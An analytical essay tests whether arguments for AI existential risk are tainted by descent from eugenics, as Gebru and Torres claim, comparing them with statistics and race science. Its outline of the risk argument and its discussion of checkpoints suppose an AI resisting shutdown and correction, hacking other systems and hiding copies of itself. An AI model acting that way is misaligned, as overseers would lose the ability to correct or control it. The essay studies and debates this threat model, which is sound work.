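# Whether AI existential risk arguments resemble statistics or race science in pedigree

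## What the comparison asks and how to test it

According to the AI risk argument, AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Part of the dispute over this argument concerns its pedigree, meaning who first held the idea, why they held it and what else they believed. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace it back through transhumanism to eugenics. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human physical and mental limits, and eugenics is the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children. These critics think this ancestry is a reason to distrust the argument.

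Scientists, however, kept the eugenicists' statistical methods while slowly dropping their racial rankings. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also invented the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. His protégé Karl Pearson devised the chi-squared test, and Ronald Fisher spread significance testing through the sciences with a 1925 textbook. Researchers everywhere now use their methods, including in drug and crop trials. All three men campaigned for eugenics and believed that human groups differ in inborn mental ability. In Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, the mathematician Aubrey Clayton quotes Galton's 1869 judgment that the average Black intellect stood "some two grades below our own", Pearson's 1925 warning that Jewish immigrants would become "a parasitic race", and Fisher's dissent from a UNESCO statement against racism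 in the early 1950s.

Descent from eugenicists cannot by itself show whether an idea is sound, because sound and unsound ideas share it. It is more useful to find out what made statistics sound and race science (research that claims to show innate ranked differences between human races) unsound, and then to look for those features in the AI risk argument.

### The argument in question

In plain use an existential risk is a risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The case that AI poses such a risk comes in many versions, and most of them share these steps:

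1. People build AI systems far more capable than any human.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their makers intend.
3. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps its resources and avoids shutdown, so a system with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction.
4. People fail to correct the problem in time.
5. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

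*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, presents a strong version of the argument. MIRI holds that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that systems beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. If researchers build such systems with anything like present methods, MIRI expects extinction. Some of the supporting evidence is easy to check. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Other parts rest on judgment, and people who accept every step can still disagree widely about the odds. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within 20 years, and elsewhere more than 50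 per cent. The conclusion has about a 41 per cent chance if each of the first four steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, and about a 6 per cent chance if each has a 50 per cent chance.

None of the steps mentions heredity, race or the breeding of better people. The phrase "more capable" may bring in the single scale of intelligence behind IQ testing, but settling that requires examining what the argument depends on, which a list of its intellectual ancestors does not show.

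### When an origin counts against a claim

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin alone ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects the rule against this fallacy to a distinction that philosophers have widely accepted since Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work. The context of discovery is how somebody came to think of a claim, and the context of justification is what supports it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but whether to accept it still depends on the experiment.

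But the rule has limits, because the cause of a belief is sometimes also the reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of somebody who thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that the child's name is Owen. That memory caused the belief and is also good evidence for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the best-known advocates of the AI risk argument, makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy*. People who cannot work through a chess position themselves trust the computer Deep Blue's move because they know how the program searches for moves. If that process were not reliable, they should no longer trust the move.

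Other origins weaken a belief. The philosopher Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses factors such as upbringing that shape people's beliefs without bearing on whether those beliefs are true. Religion is a familiar example. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the theory that belief in gods is a by-product of a human tendency to attribute things like rustling leaves to an agent. If people would sense invisible agents whether or not any existed, then sensing them is little evidence that they exist.

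A ratio makes this exact. Write P for probability and compare how likely people are to hold a belief in the two possible cases:

P(belief held if true) / P(belief held if false)

Suppose a group would hold a belief with probability 0.9 if it were true and also 0.9 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the group's conviction is no evidence either way. If the second probability were 0.3, the ratio would be 3. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who started at a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) would stay there if the ratio were 1. If it were 3, the odds would rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

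A debunking argument tries to show that the ratio is close to 1, meaning that these people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Even if the argument succeeds completely, the claim may still be true, because a ratio of 1 only returns a reader to the odds they would have given the claim before learning that anyone believed it. To push the odds below that point, a critic would need to show that the group is more likely to hold the belief when it is false, which is much harder. Suppose a historian proved that early transhumanists would have predicted dangerous superhuman machines whether or not the prediction was true, because it suited their hopes and their sense of importance. A reader should then give no weight to their conviction, but would still have to judge their arguments. For example, engineers can investigate, without knowing anything about transhumanism, whether training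 gives AI systems the intended goals.

That defence works less well when readers cannot check the argument themselves. A reader who relies on an advocate's sense of how likely step four is has adopted the advocate's judgment, so whatever biased that judgment matters again. An advocate who states only true premises can also mislead people by leaving out opposing considerations, and a person with a stake in the answer is likely to search harder for considerations on one side than the other.

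Agreement among several groups adds evidence only to the extent that they reached the view independently. Two groups that each supply a factor of 3 together supply a factor of 9 if neither influenced the other, but only 3 if one simply learned the view from the other.

### Four tests and two model cases

Four tests apply to an idea with a bad pedigree: whether people can separate it from its originators' values and judgment, whether others reached it independently, whether its content includes contested values, and whether it has been checked against results that could refute it.

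A claim is separable if people who reject the originators' values can state it, use it and check it. A dispute among British geneticists gives a mathematical example. Eugenicists wanted to stop people whom they labelled "feebleminded" from having children, and many thought that the condition came from a single recessive gene, which shows itself only in people who inherit a copy from each parent. If a fraction q of all copies are the recessive version, and people mate at random, then q² of the population has the condition. If none of those people have children, q falls to q/(1 + q) in the next generation. For example, if 1 person in 100 is affected at first, q falls from 0.1 to 0.0909 and the affected share falls from 1 per cent to 0.83 per cent, a drop of 17.4 per cent. Fisher published that figure in 1924 in support of eugenic policy. Reginald Punnett, another eugenicist, had already used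 the same kind of reasoning to show that reducing the affected share from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, and opponents of eugenics had cited his number as proof that sterilisation was futile.

All of these people could do the same calculation. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute and a later, stranger reversal. Lionel Penrose, a physician who thought eugenics unscientific, succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. He used Fisher's 1918 method for dividing variation in a trait into its sources to argue that environment mattered more to mental disability than eugenicists had supposed.

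The eugenicists' picture of the people they were counting did not transfer. Penrose's survey at Colchester, published in 1938, found that "mental deficiency" had a great variety of causes. Pearson's 1925 study of Jewish immigrant children had the same weakness in a racial setting. Pearson found no significant link between teachers' ratings of the children's intelligence and the home conditions he had measured, and concluded that better conditions would not help. That conclusion assumes that teachers' ratings measure intelligence and that a few facts about health, cleanliness and nutrition capture how a home affects a child. There is little reason to accept either assumption without Pearson's convictions.

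Statistics does fairly well on independent arrival. *The ideologues* (2022), the biologist Jerry Coyne's reply to Clayton on Why Evolution Is True, quotes a colleague who points out that astronomers and physicists such as Gauss and Laplace worked out the normal distribution and least-squares estimation to deal with measurement error, long before Galton. William Gosset developed the t-test for the Guinness brewery. Lakens (2021) writes in *Jerzy Neyman* that most scientists who test hypotheses now follow Neyman and Egon Pearson (Karl's son) rather than Fisher, and that Neyman opposed discrimination all his life. But Neyman had gone to London in 1925 to learn from Karl Pearson, so this is a case of someone with opposite politics taking over and remaking a field, not of separate discovery.

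Believers in racial hierarchy could also point to agreement across countries. Much of this agreement passed from teacher to pupil. Charles Davenport, who founded the Eugenics Record Office in New York in 1910, had learned the statistical case for eugenics from Galton and Pearson in person. Some of it did not spread this way, as when French researchers claimed in the 1860s to have found two races in the heights of soldiers from a single district. But even this agreement came from people who shared the assumptions of colonial powers. The 0.9/0.9 case fits them well, because they would probably have believed in a racial hierarchy whatever the facts were.

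Contested values are easy to find in Galton, whose chapter on race was titled "The Comparative Worth of Different Races", whereas a correlation between rainfall and wheat yield contains no such judgment. The test is harder to apply because defenders of race science have always claimed neutrality too. Pearson introduced the 1925 study with the words "We have no axes to grind". *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) describes present-day defenders who appeal to a separation between research and its application. An author's declaration of neutrality therefore counts for little, and one has to examine the content of the claim itself. A claim that contains a value can still be sound, as when medicine assumes that health is good. The test identifies which part of a claim needs a moral defence as well as evidence.

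The last test is whether the claims can be refuted. Anyone can run a significance test on thousands of simulated datasets with no effect in them and see whether it gives false positives at the stated rate. Race science's claim that races are deep natural divisions is looser, but it can also be tested. If it were right, a large share of human genetic variation should lie between races. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin measured this with 17 protein and blood-group systems. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* (Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2022) reports that he found 85.4 per cent of the variation within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race and 6.3 per cent between races. Later studies with far more genetic markers, other populations and other statistics agreed.

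Lewontin's percentages do not on their own rule out an average difference in a particular trait, so a second line of work matters too. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that because IQ was highly heritable, society could not close the gap between white and non-white Americans. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, recall that models by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman countered this argument by showing that a trait can look highly heritable without any genes being involved when parents pass on habits and knowledge.

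These refutations arrived very late. *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?* (Hu, 2025) describes an 1894 exchange between a prison doctor, M. V. Ball, and the statistician Frederick Hoffman. Ball argued that the higher death rate of Black prisoners reflected poverty and living conditions, and rightly asked for comparisons between people of the same social class. Hoffman replied with more data, insisted that the differences were "physical and permanent", and two years later published a 329-page book that won respect as the most thorough statistical treatment of the subject. Hu's explanation is that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and most readers at the time shared Hoffman's. Race science's main premises survived decades of peer review and expert debate.

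Race science also ended partly for reasons other than evidence. *Science, Society, and Dismantling Racism* attributes the decisive push to the crimes of the Nazis. When UNESCO declared in 1950 that nobody could rank the races, geneticists and physical anthropologists objected strongly, as *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* records. Physical anthropologists were still split about evenly over race in a 1985 survey, and *Anthropologists' views on race, ancestry, and genetics* dates a reported consensus against it only to 2009. Expert acceptance at a given moment is therefore a poor substitute for a real test. Results deserve the most weight when people with opposed starting assumptions would interpret them the same way.

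| Test | Statistical methods | Race science |
|---|---|---|
| Separable from the originators' values and judgment? | Yes. Opponents of eugenics used the same methods | No. The rankings depended on the rankers' assumptions |
| Reached independently? | Partly. Astronomers and a brewer contributed; others built on Pearson | Hardly. Believers shared teachers and a colonial outlook |
| Contested values in the content? | Not in the mathematics, though sometimes in its use | Yes. It graded people by worth |
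| Exposed to results that could refute it? | Yes, and the mathematics held | Yes, but late, and it failed |

### Clayton's dissent

Clayton thinks that the verdict on statistics is too kind, and his objection concerns the method itself. In a significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no effect (for instance, that two groups have the same average), measures how far the data depart from that assumption, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a departure at least as large. If that is less than 5 per cent of the time, the researcher calls the result significant. In the Nautilus article, Clayton argues that this procedure suited people who wanted to show that groups differ and did not much care by how much or why. One of Pearson's early examples used skulls from early medieval German graves. He took the lopsided spread of their measurements to mean that two races were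 buried there.

With enough data, significance tests will detect a relationship between almost any two variables. In 1968 the psychologists David Lykken and Paul Meehl examined 57,000 questionnaires from Minnesota high school students and cross-tabulated the answers in 105 ways. All 105 associations were statistically significant, including one between birth order and religious views. Clayton sees this defect as a remnant of the tests' original purpose. *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (Clayton 2024) extends the charge to correlation, arguing that it lets an author hint at a cause without having to defend one. In 1904 Pearson found that siblings resembled each other in personality about as closely as in eye colour, and declared personality equally hereditary without considering the effects of shared homes and schooling.

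Some of the replies are historical. Coyne, on Why Evolution Is True, points out that Pearson built the chi-squared test to analyze measurements of crab shells, as Clayton's own article reports. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) traces much of Fisher's statistical work to practical problems, especially at the Rothamsted agricultural station. But Aylward and colleagues report that the Eugenics Education Society paid the young Fisher £100 a year for a quarter of his working time, and that he wrote several important early papers in its offices. Clayton goes too far in saying that the trio refined significance testing "specifically" for evolutionary and eugenic arguments, but eugenics does seem to have helped make Fisher's career possible.

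The other reply doesn't depend on the history. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* that the methods "hold up just fine" without the racism, though he conceded that statisticians had been wrong for years to treat racism as marginal to their field's past. Anyone can check a derivation, whatever its author believed. The faults that Clayton describes can be checked in the same way. The psychologist Edwin Boring warned in 1919 that a statistical hypothesis is never the whole of a scientific one, and Lykken and Meehl needed only questionnaires to make their point. Knowing about Galton may help a critic decide where to look for a fault, but showing that the fault is there takes mathematics or data. The usual repairs, such as reporting the size of an effect and looking for its cause, are themselves statistical. Clayton's article asks statisticians to repair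 the logic and stop claiming perfect objectivity, which is milder than abandoning the tests altogether, as Coyne accuses him of wanting.

One part of the dissent still stands. Mathematicians can verify that a test answers its question correctly, but they can't prove that its designers chose a good question. For fifty years researchers got correct answers to "is there any difference at all?" when they mostly needed to know how large the difference was. The AI risk argument could have a similar problem. Every step might hold up when checked, and the founders' interests might still explain why they went looking for this danger and not another.

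## The case that AI risk arguments are tainted as race science was

Gebru and Torres made the fullest version of this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They mainly criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can. To explain why so many well-funded companies adopted that goal, they trace the values behind it to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They treat the AI risk argument as half of a single story in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

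### From Galton to the AI companies

Their history begins with Francis Galton. The first wave of eugenicists tried to change whole populations over many generations by encouraging more births among people they considered fit ("positive" eugenics) and preventing others from having children ("negative" eugenics). California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, recounts that Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

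According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a second wave of eugenics followed in the 1990s. By then genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within one generation, and supporters wanted individuals, not the state, to choose the alterations. They said this separated them from the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt that claim. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because eugenicists such as Julian Huxley developed it. Torres explained the reasoning in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's 2023 public discussion with Torres and Gebru. These eugenicists saw no reason to stop at the best possible humans if breeding or technology could produce them, and hoped to create a superior "posthuman" species.

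Six more movements developed around transhumanism. Gebru and Torres named the seven together TESCREAL, after their initials. The descriptions and dates below mostly follow Globaia.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed present bodily and mental limits | The word, 1957; an organised movement, late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, guided by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
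| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a sudden break in human history | The word, 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply that skill to AI | The blog LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
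| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Oxford, late 2010s |

In the 2023 Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres gave four reasons for treating these movements as one bundle. The movements grew out of one another and share many members. They have direct links to eugenics, both through transhumanism and through a recurring worry that "less intelligent" people have too many children. Many members believe they are literally saving the world. The movements also have enormous influence, which Torres thinks may be their most important feature. The 2024 paper has a similar list but replaces the sense of mission with the shared story of paradise and doom.

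Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". This includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, as well as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers AI development a moral obligation. Torres groups them together because they all hope for the same technological utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that happens. But the AI risk argument is about that likelihood. If people who share the worldview can rate the danger anywhere from negligible to near certain, the worldview alone does not explain why some of them believe the argument.

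The link to the companies is largely financial. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, and was an early backer of DeepMind, along with Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion at OpenAI's founding in 2015. Anthropic's founders raised $704 million within a year, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist. These sums are good evidence that believers helped start the race, but weaker evidence about why it continues, because Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profit, which might be enough to keep them going. Gebru and Torres also accept that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views.

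### Prejudice and the language of safety

Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI inherited the eugenicists' prejudices along with their goals. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism as attitudes that "remain widespread" in the movement. The examples include the Extropians' mailing list, where leading figures ranked races by intelligence in the 1990s while other members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many critics regard as race science. A former effective altruist reported that leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

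Establishing that such attitudes are widespread, however, would require counting the people who hold them. Gebru and Torres instead drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. These sources can show that influential members held these views and that others put up with them, but not how many members share them.

Gebru and Torres think that presenting AGI as a danger to be managed helps a company escape blame for the harm it does now, because it can call itself an AI safety organisation. For instance, Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. When somebody raised present harms such as biometric surveillance with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even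 matter". Gebru and Torres also see warnings of doom as part of the sales pitch, because the warnings imply that only the right people can be trusted to build AGI.

They recommend building systems for defined tasks. Engineers normally test a product against the job it has to do and the conditions it will work in. AGI is supposed to do any job in any conditions, so no set of tests could cover its uses. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users kept getting authoritative-sounding nonsense.

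This part of the case doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. It is close to AI risk advocates' own complaint that companies are building systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate. But many of those advocates want research into making general systems safe, while Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on such systems and build narrower ones.

### Digital eugenics

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, goes further and argues that the new eugenics is in one respect more radical than the old, because earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over from humanity. Torres calls the version that gives up biology altogether "digital eugenics" and says people could reach it by uploading their minds to computers or by building separate AI systems to succeed them.

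Torres thinks either would end the human species. Torres argues that an uploaded copy would be somebody else and the original person would be dead, because a computer could run two copies of the same mind, and one self cannot coherently be in two places at once.

Some people in the AI industry openly welcome AI successors to humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on the "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He reported that researchers from all the top Western labs attended. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humans should engineer their own extinction once artificial creatures could make better use of the planet's resources.

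According to Torres, supporters of such plans can still claim to oppose human extinction because "humanity" and "extinction" are ambiguous. They may use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants. They may also care only about "final extinction", in which the species dies out without successors, and not about "terminal extinction", in which it dies out whether or not it has successors. Someone who hears them warn of extinction may wrongly assume that they want *Homo sapiens* to continue.

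This is a fair warning about language, but Torres's conclusion that pro-extinctionism is "closer to the mainstream" in Silicon Valley rests on a small number of conspicuous people. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. Three months later, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres noted that Yudkowsky insists people do not face that choice. The ambiguity affects what AI risk advocates want more than what they predict. If an AI system killed everyone before any posthumans existed, the human species would be gone under either definition.

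By 2026 the charge had become familiar among critics of the industry. The socialist magazine Jacobin (2025) had published a version of Torres's account. In September 2026, Maréchal (2026) brought the charge to policymakers in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* and described the belief system as a cult. Maréchal also complained that only a small community of scholars and journalists had studied it and that most political and media elites avoided the subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a November paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, repeated Gebru and Torres's history and added that the humanity the movement hopes to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people.

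### Origins, priorities and facts

Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about the drive to build AGI, but Gebru has also applied the charge to people who warn against it. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote about the dangers of "rogue AI" and cited Nick Bostrom. Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided "to FULLY align himself" with the bundle, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes other critics who go further and trace every concern about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to eugenics.

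Critics who say such things often run three claims together:

- The movement behind the AI risk argument has bad origins and has kept some of the prejudices.
- Its priorities serve the powerful and neglect people whom AI already harms.
- Its factual claims about AI are false.

Gebru and Torres argue at length that the origins are bad, and in their account of safety language they argue that the priorities serve the powerful. Gebru was blunter in the 2023 Truthdig discussion, where she said the ideology suits billionaires because it gives them the task of saving humanity without requiring them to give up their wealth or stop exploiting their workers. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that warnings of existential risk help justify leaving control of AGI to a few people.

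Both of these claims could be true and the AI risk argument could still be sound. A contractor who sells flood defences profits from a warning that the local dam is about to burst. Townspeople would be wise to get a second opinion, but the contractor's profit doesn't affect whether the dam will burst.

Gebru and Torres say less against the factual claims. They point out that earlier attempts to build AGI mostly failed, and they deny that the present race is a scientific or engineering endeavour. If that were a reason to think nobody will build AGI, it would undercut the first step of the AI risk argument. But a history of eugenics has no bearing on the later steps, which concern the goals AI systems acquire and whether people could correct them.

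The comparison with race science requires the claim about facts, or something close to it. Statistics also had bad origins and served eugenic policies, but only race science failed when researchers checked it. A critic would have to find a similar failure in the AI risk argument, or show that its steps are unsupported without the movement's own assumptions. The most likely place to find either is the idea of intelligence, which *Whose Safety?* traces to first-wave eugenicists.

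Gebru and Torres disagree about the facts. Gebru told the 2023 audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype" and to watch the dangers of existing systems. In the 2025 Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres reasons, much as MIRI does, that a system that could outmanoeuvre people in every important way would probably destroy them as a side effect of its own projects, as road builders destroy ant colonies.

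Torres is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think researchers could in principle learn to control a superintelligence. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that a system that keeps rewriting itself would need a safety device that worked forever, and considers this as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. In an earlier Washington Post article, reported by Futurism's *Come For Us All*, Torres urged governments to slow or pause AI research if researchers would not. Torres now wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. MIRI also wants to halt development, but only until people know how to proceed safely, because it thinks never building such systems "would be tragic".

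Torres, who co-wrote the eugenics charge, has rejected the longtermist movement's values but still accepts its central warning. This agreement isn't independent confirmation of the warning, because Torres spent years in the movement before turning against it.

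## The cases that they are separable, in whole or in part

Torres rejects the movement's values but still thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so at least one person accepts the risk argument without the values. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that many others do too. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one idea in the bundle as holding all the rest, when it is not unusual for an effective altruist to accept the case about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Brennan doesn't dispute the lineage itself, though the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh do.

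Brennan doesn't say how many such people there are, just as Gebru and Torres don't say how many are prejudiced. But a few clear cases of people who hold one belief without the other are enough to show that the first doesn't require the second.

### What boosters and alarmists share

Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can help outsiders see assumptions that people stop noticing when they mostly talk to others who share them. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it would lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

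The AI risk argument depends on some of these assumptions more than others. Its first step requires something like the claim that human minds are not special, because otherwise machines might never overtake them. A strange future and the importance of AI would mostly follow from machines overtaking people, and none of the five steps depends on space settlement.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate will depend on whether they think AI could cause extinction within 30 years. *Why They Disagree* (2025) gives this some support. It breaks the views of Andreessen and Yudkowsky into separate premises and finds that they disagree about whether the AI risk argument has any testable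 content and whether its account of how an AI would escape is coherent. But the two men share most of a worldview, so comparing them cannot show what divides either from Torres.

Brennan isn't consistent about this either. Near the end of the essay, Brennan describes the disagreement with Torres as "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The two statements are compatible only if one is about which dangers are real and the other is about what future to want. The AI risk argument is about which dangers are real.

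### Häggström on ethics and safety

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reaches a similar view by examining a dispute between two research fields. AI ethics deals mainly with the harms of present systems, such as bias and misinformation, and AI safety mainly with the loss of control over future ones. Some AI ethicists want safety researchers to stop talking about extinction. Häggström thinks the merits of this demand depend largely on whether the risk is real. His argument that it is real resembles the five steps but adds that people could build such machines in the not-too-distant future.

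One argument that machines can surpass people is that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, which is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. The argument assumes that minds are part of nature and that intelligence is a kind of information processing. A critic can reject either assumption, but the history of eugenics does not help decide whether they are true.

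Häggström calls Gebru and Torres's method "grievance archaeology", but he concedes part of Torres's account of how the movement behaves. Torres argues that even advocates who now want to slow AI down are untrustworthy, because they will join the race as soon as they think somebody has solved alignment. *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of apocalypse drives members of the movement to build superintelligence first. Häggström admits that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement about extinction and kept racing, and that safety researchers long avoided talk of a slowdown for fear of looking like Luddites. This is a good reason to be careful about whom to trust with AI policy, but it doesn't weaken his case for the risk.

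Häggström then makes a similar argument about his opponents. He suggests that many AI ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody alike. This is also a debunking argument, and it settles just as little. Häggström labels it as speculation and acknowledges that his sympathies are with AI safety. He offers it only after claiming that the ethicists' counterarguments are weak, but his one example is a panel debate in which he took part.

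### Objections that leave pedigree out

Newspapers sometimes dismiss the argument because of its origins. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article that described existential risk from AI as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Other sceptics challenge the premises. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from self-improving AI to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) writes out three objections common in the press, each as premises and a conclusion, and finds all three inadequate.

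According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. On this view, society has other reasons to correct those failings, so it need not devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer with a dilemma. If "frailty" means ordinary failings, there are counterexamples, such as research groups that each behave responsibly but whose results combine into something dangerous. If "frailty" is defined broadly enough to cover those cases too, every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the claim doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

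The checkpoints argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, by declining to build it, refusing it weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it would by definition surpass them at planning and persuasion, and could hack into other systems and hide copies of itself. That reply depends on the definition, which bundles many abilities into one system and comes close to the one-dimensional idea of intelligence whose history the philosopher Stephen Cave has criticised. Swoboda and colleagues think never building the system is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023.

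Experiments can partly test the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the studies, the catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one study, they also lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That decrease fell just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the next study.

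A few headlines about existential risk probably don't make readers care less about bias or job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open how the narrative affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it has little effect on these either. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

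None of these three objections mentions eugenics. They are poor objections, and rebutting them doesn't show that the AI risk argument is sound, because a different objection could still refute it.

### The mixed position

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain about funding, among other things, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. AlgorithmWatch nevertheless takes long-term risks seriously. Loi and colleagues accept the moral claim that people should try to leave future generations a decent world, but reject what they call the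 "problematic intellectual apparatus" that comes with it.

Part of that apparatus is technological determinism. Once people assume that AGI is coming, they discuss how to align it and stop discussing which systems to build and who should control them. The charge of determinism fits Sam Altman, who announced in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development as a pessimistic example, but the charge fits him badly because anyone who demands a halt must think people can choose one.

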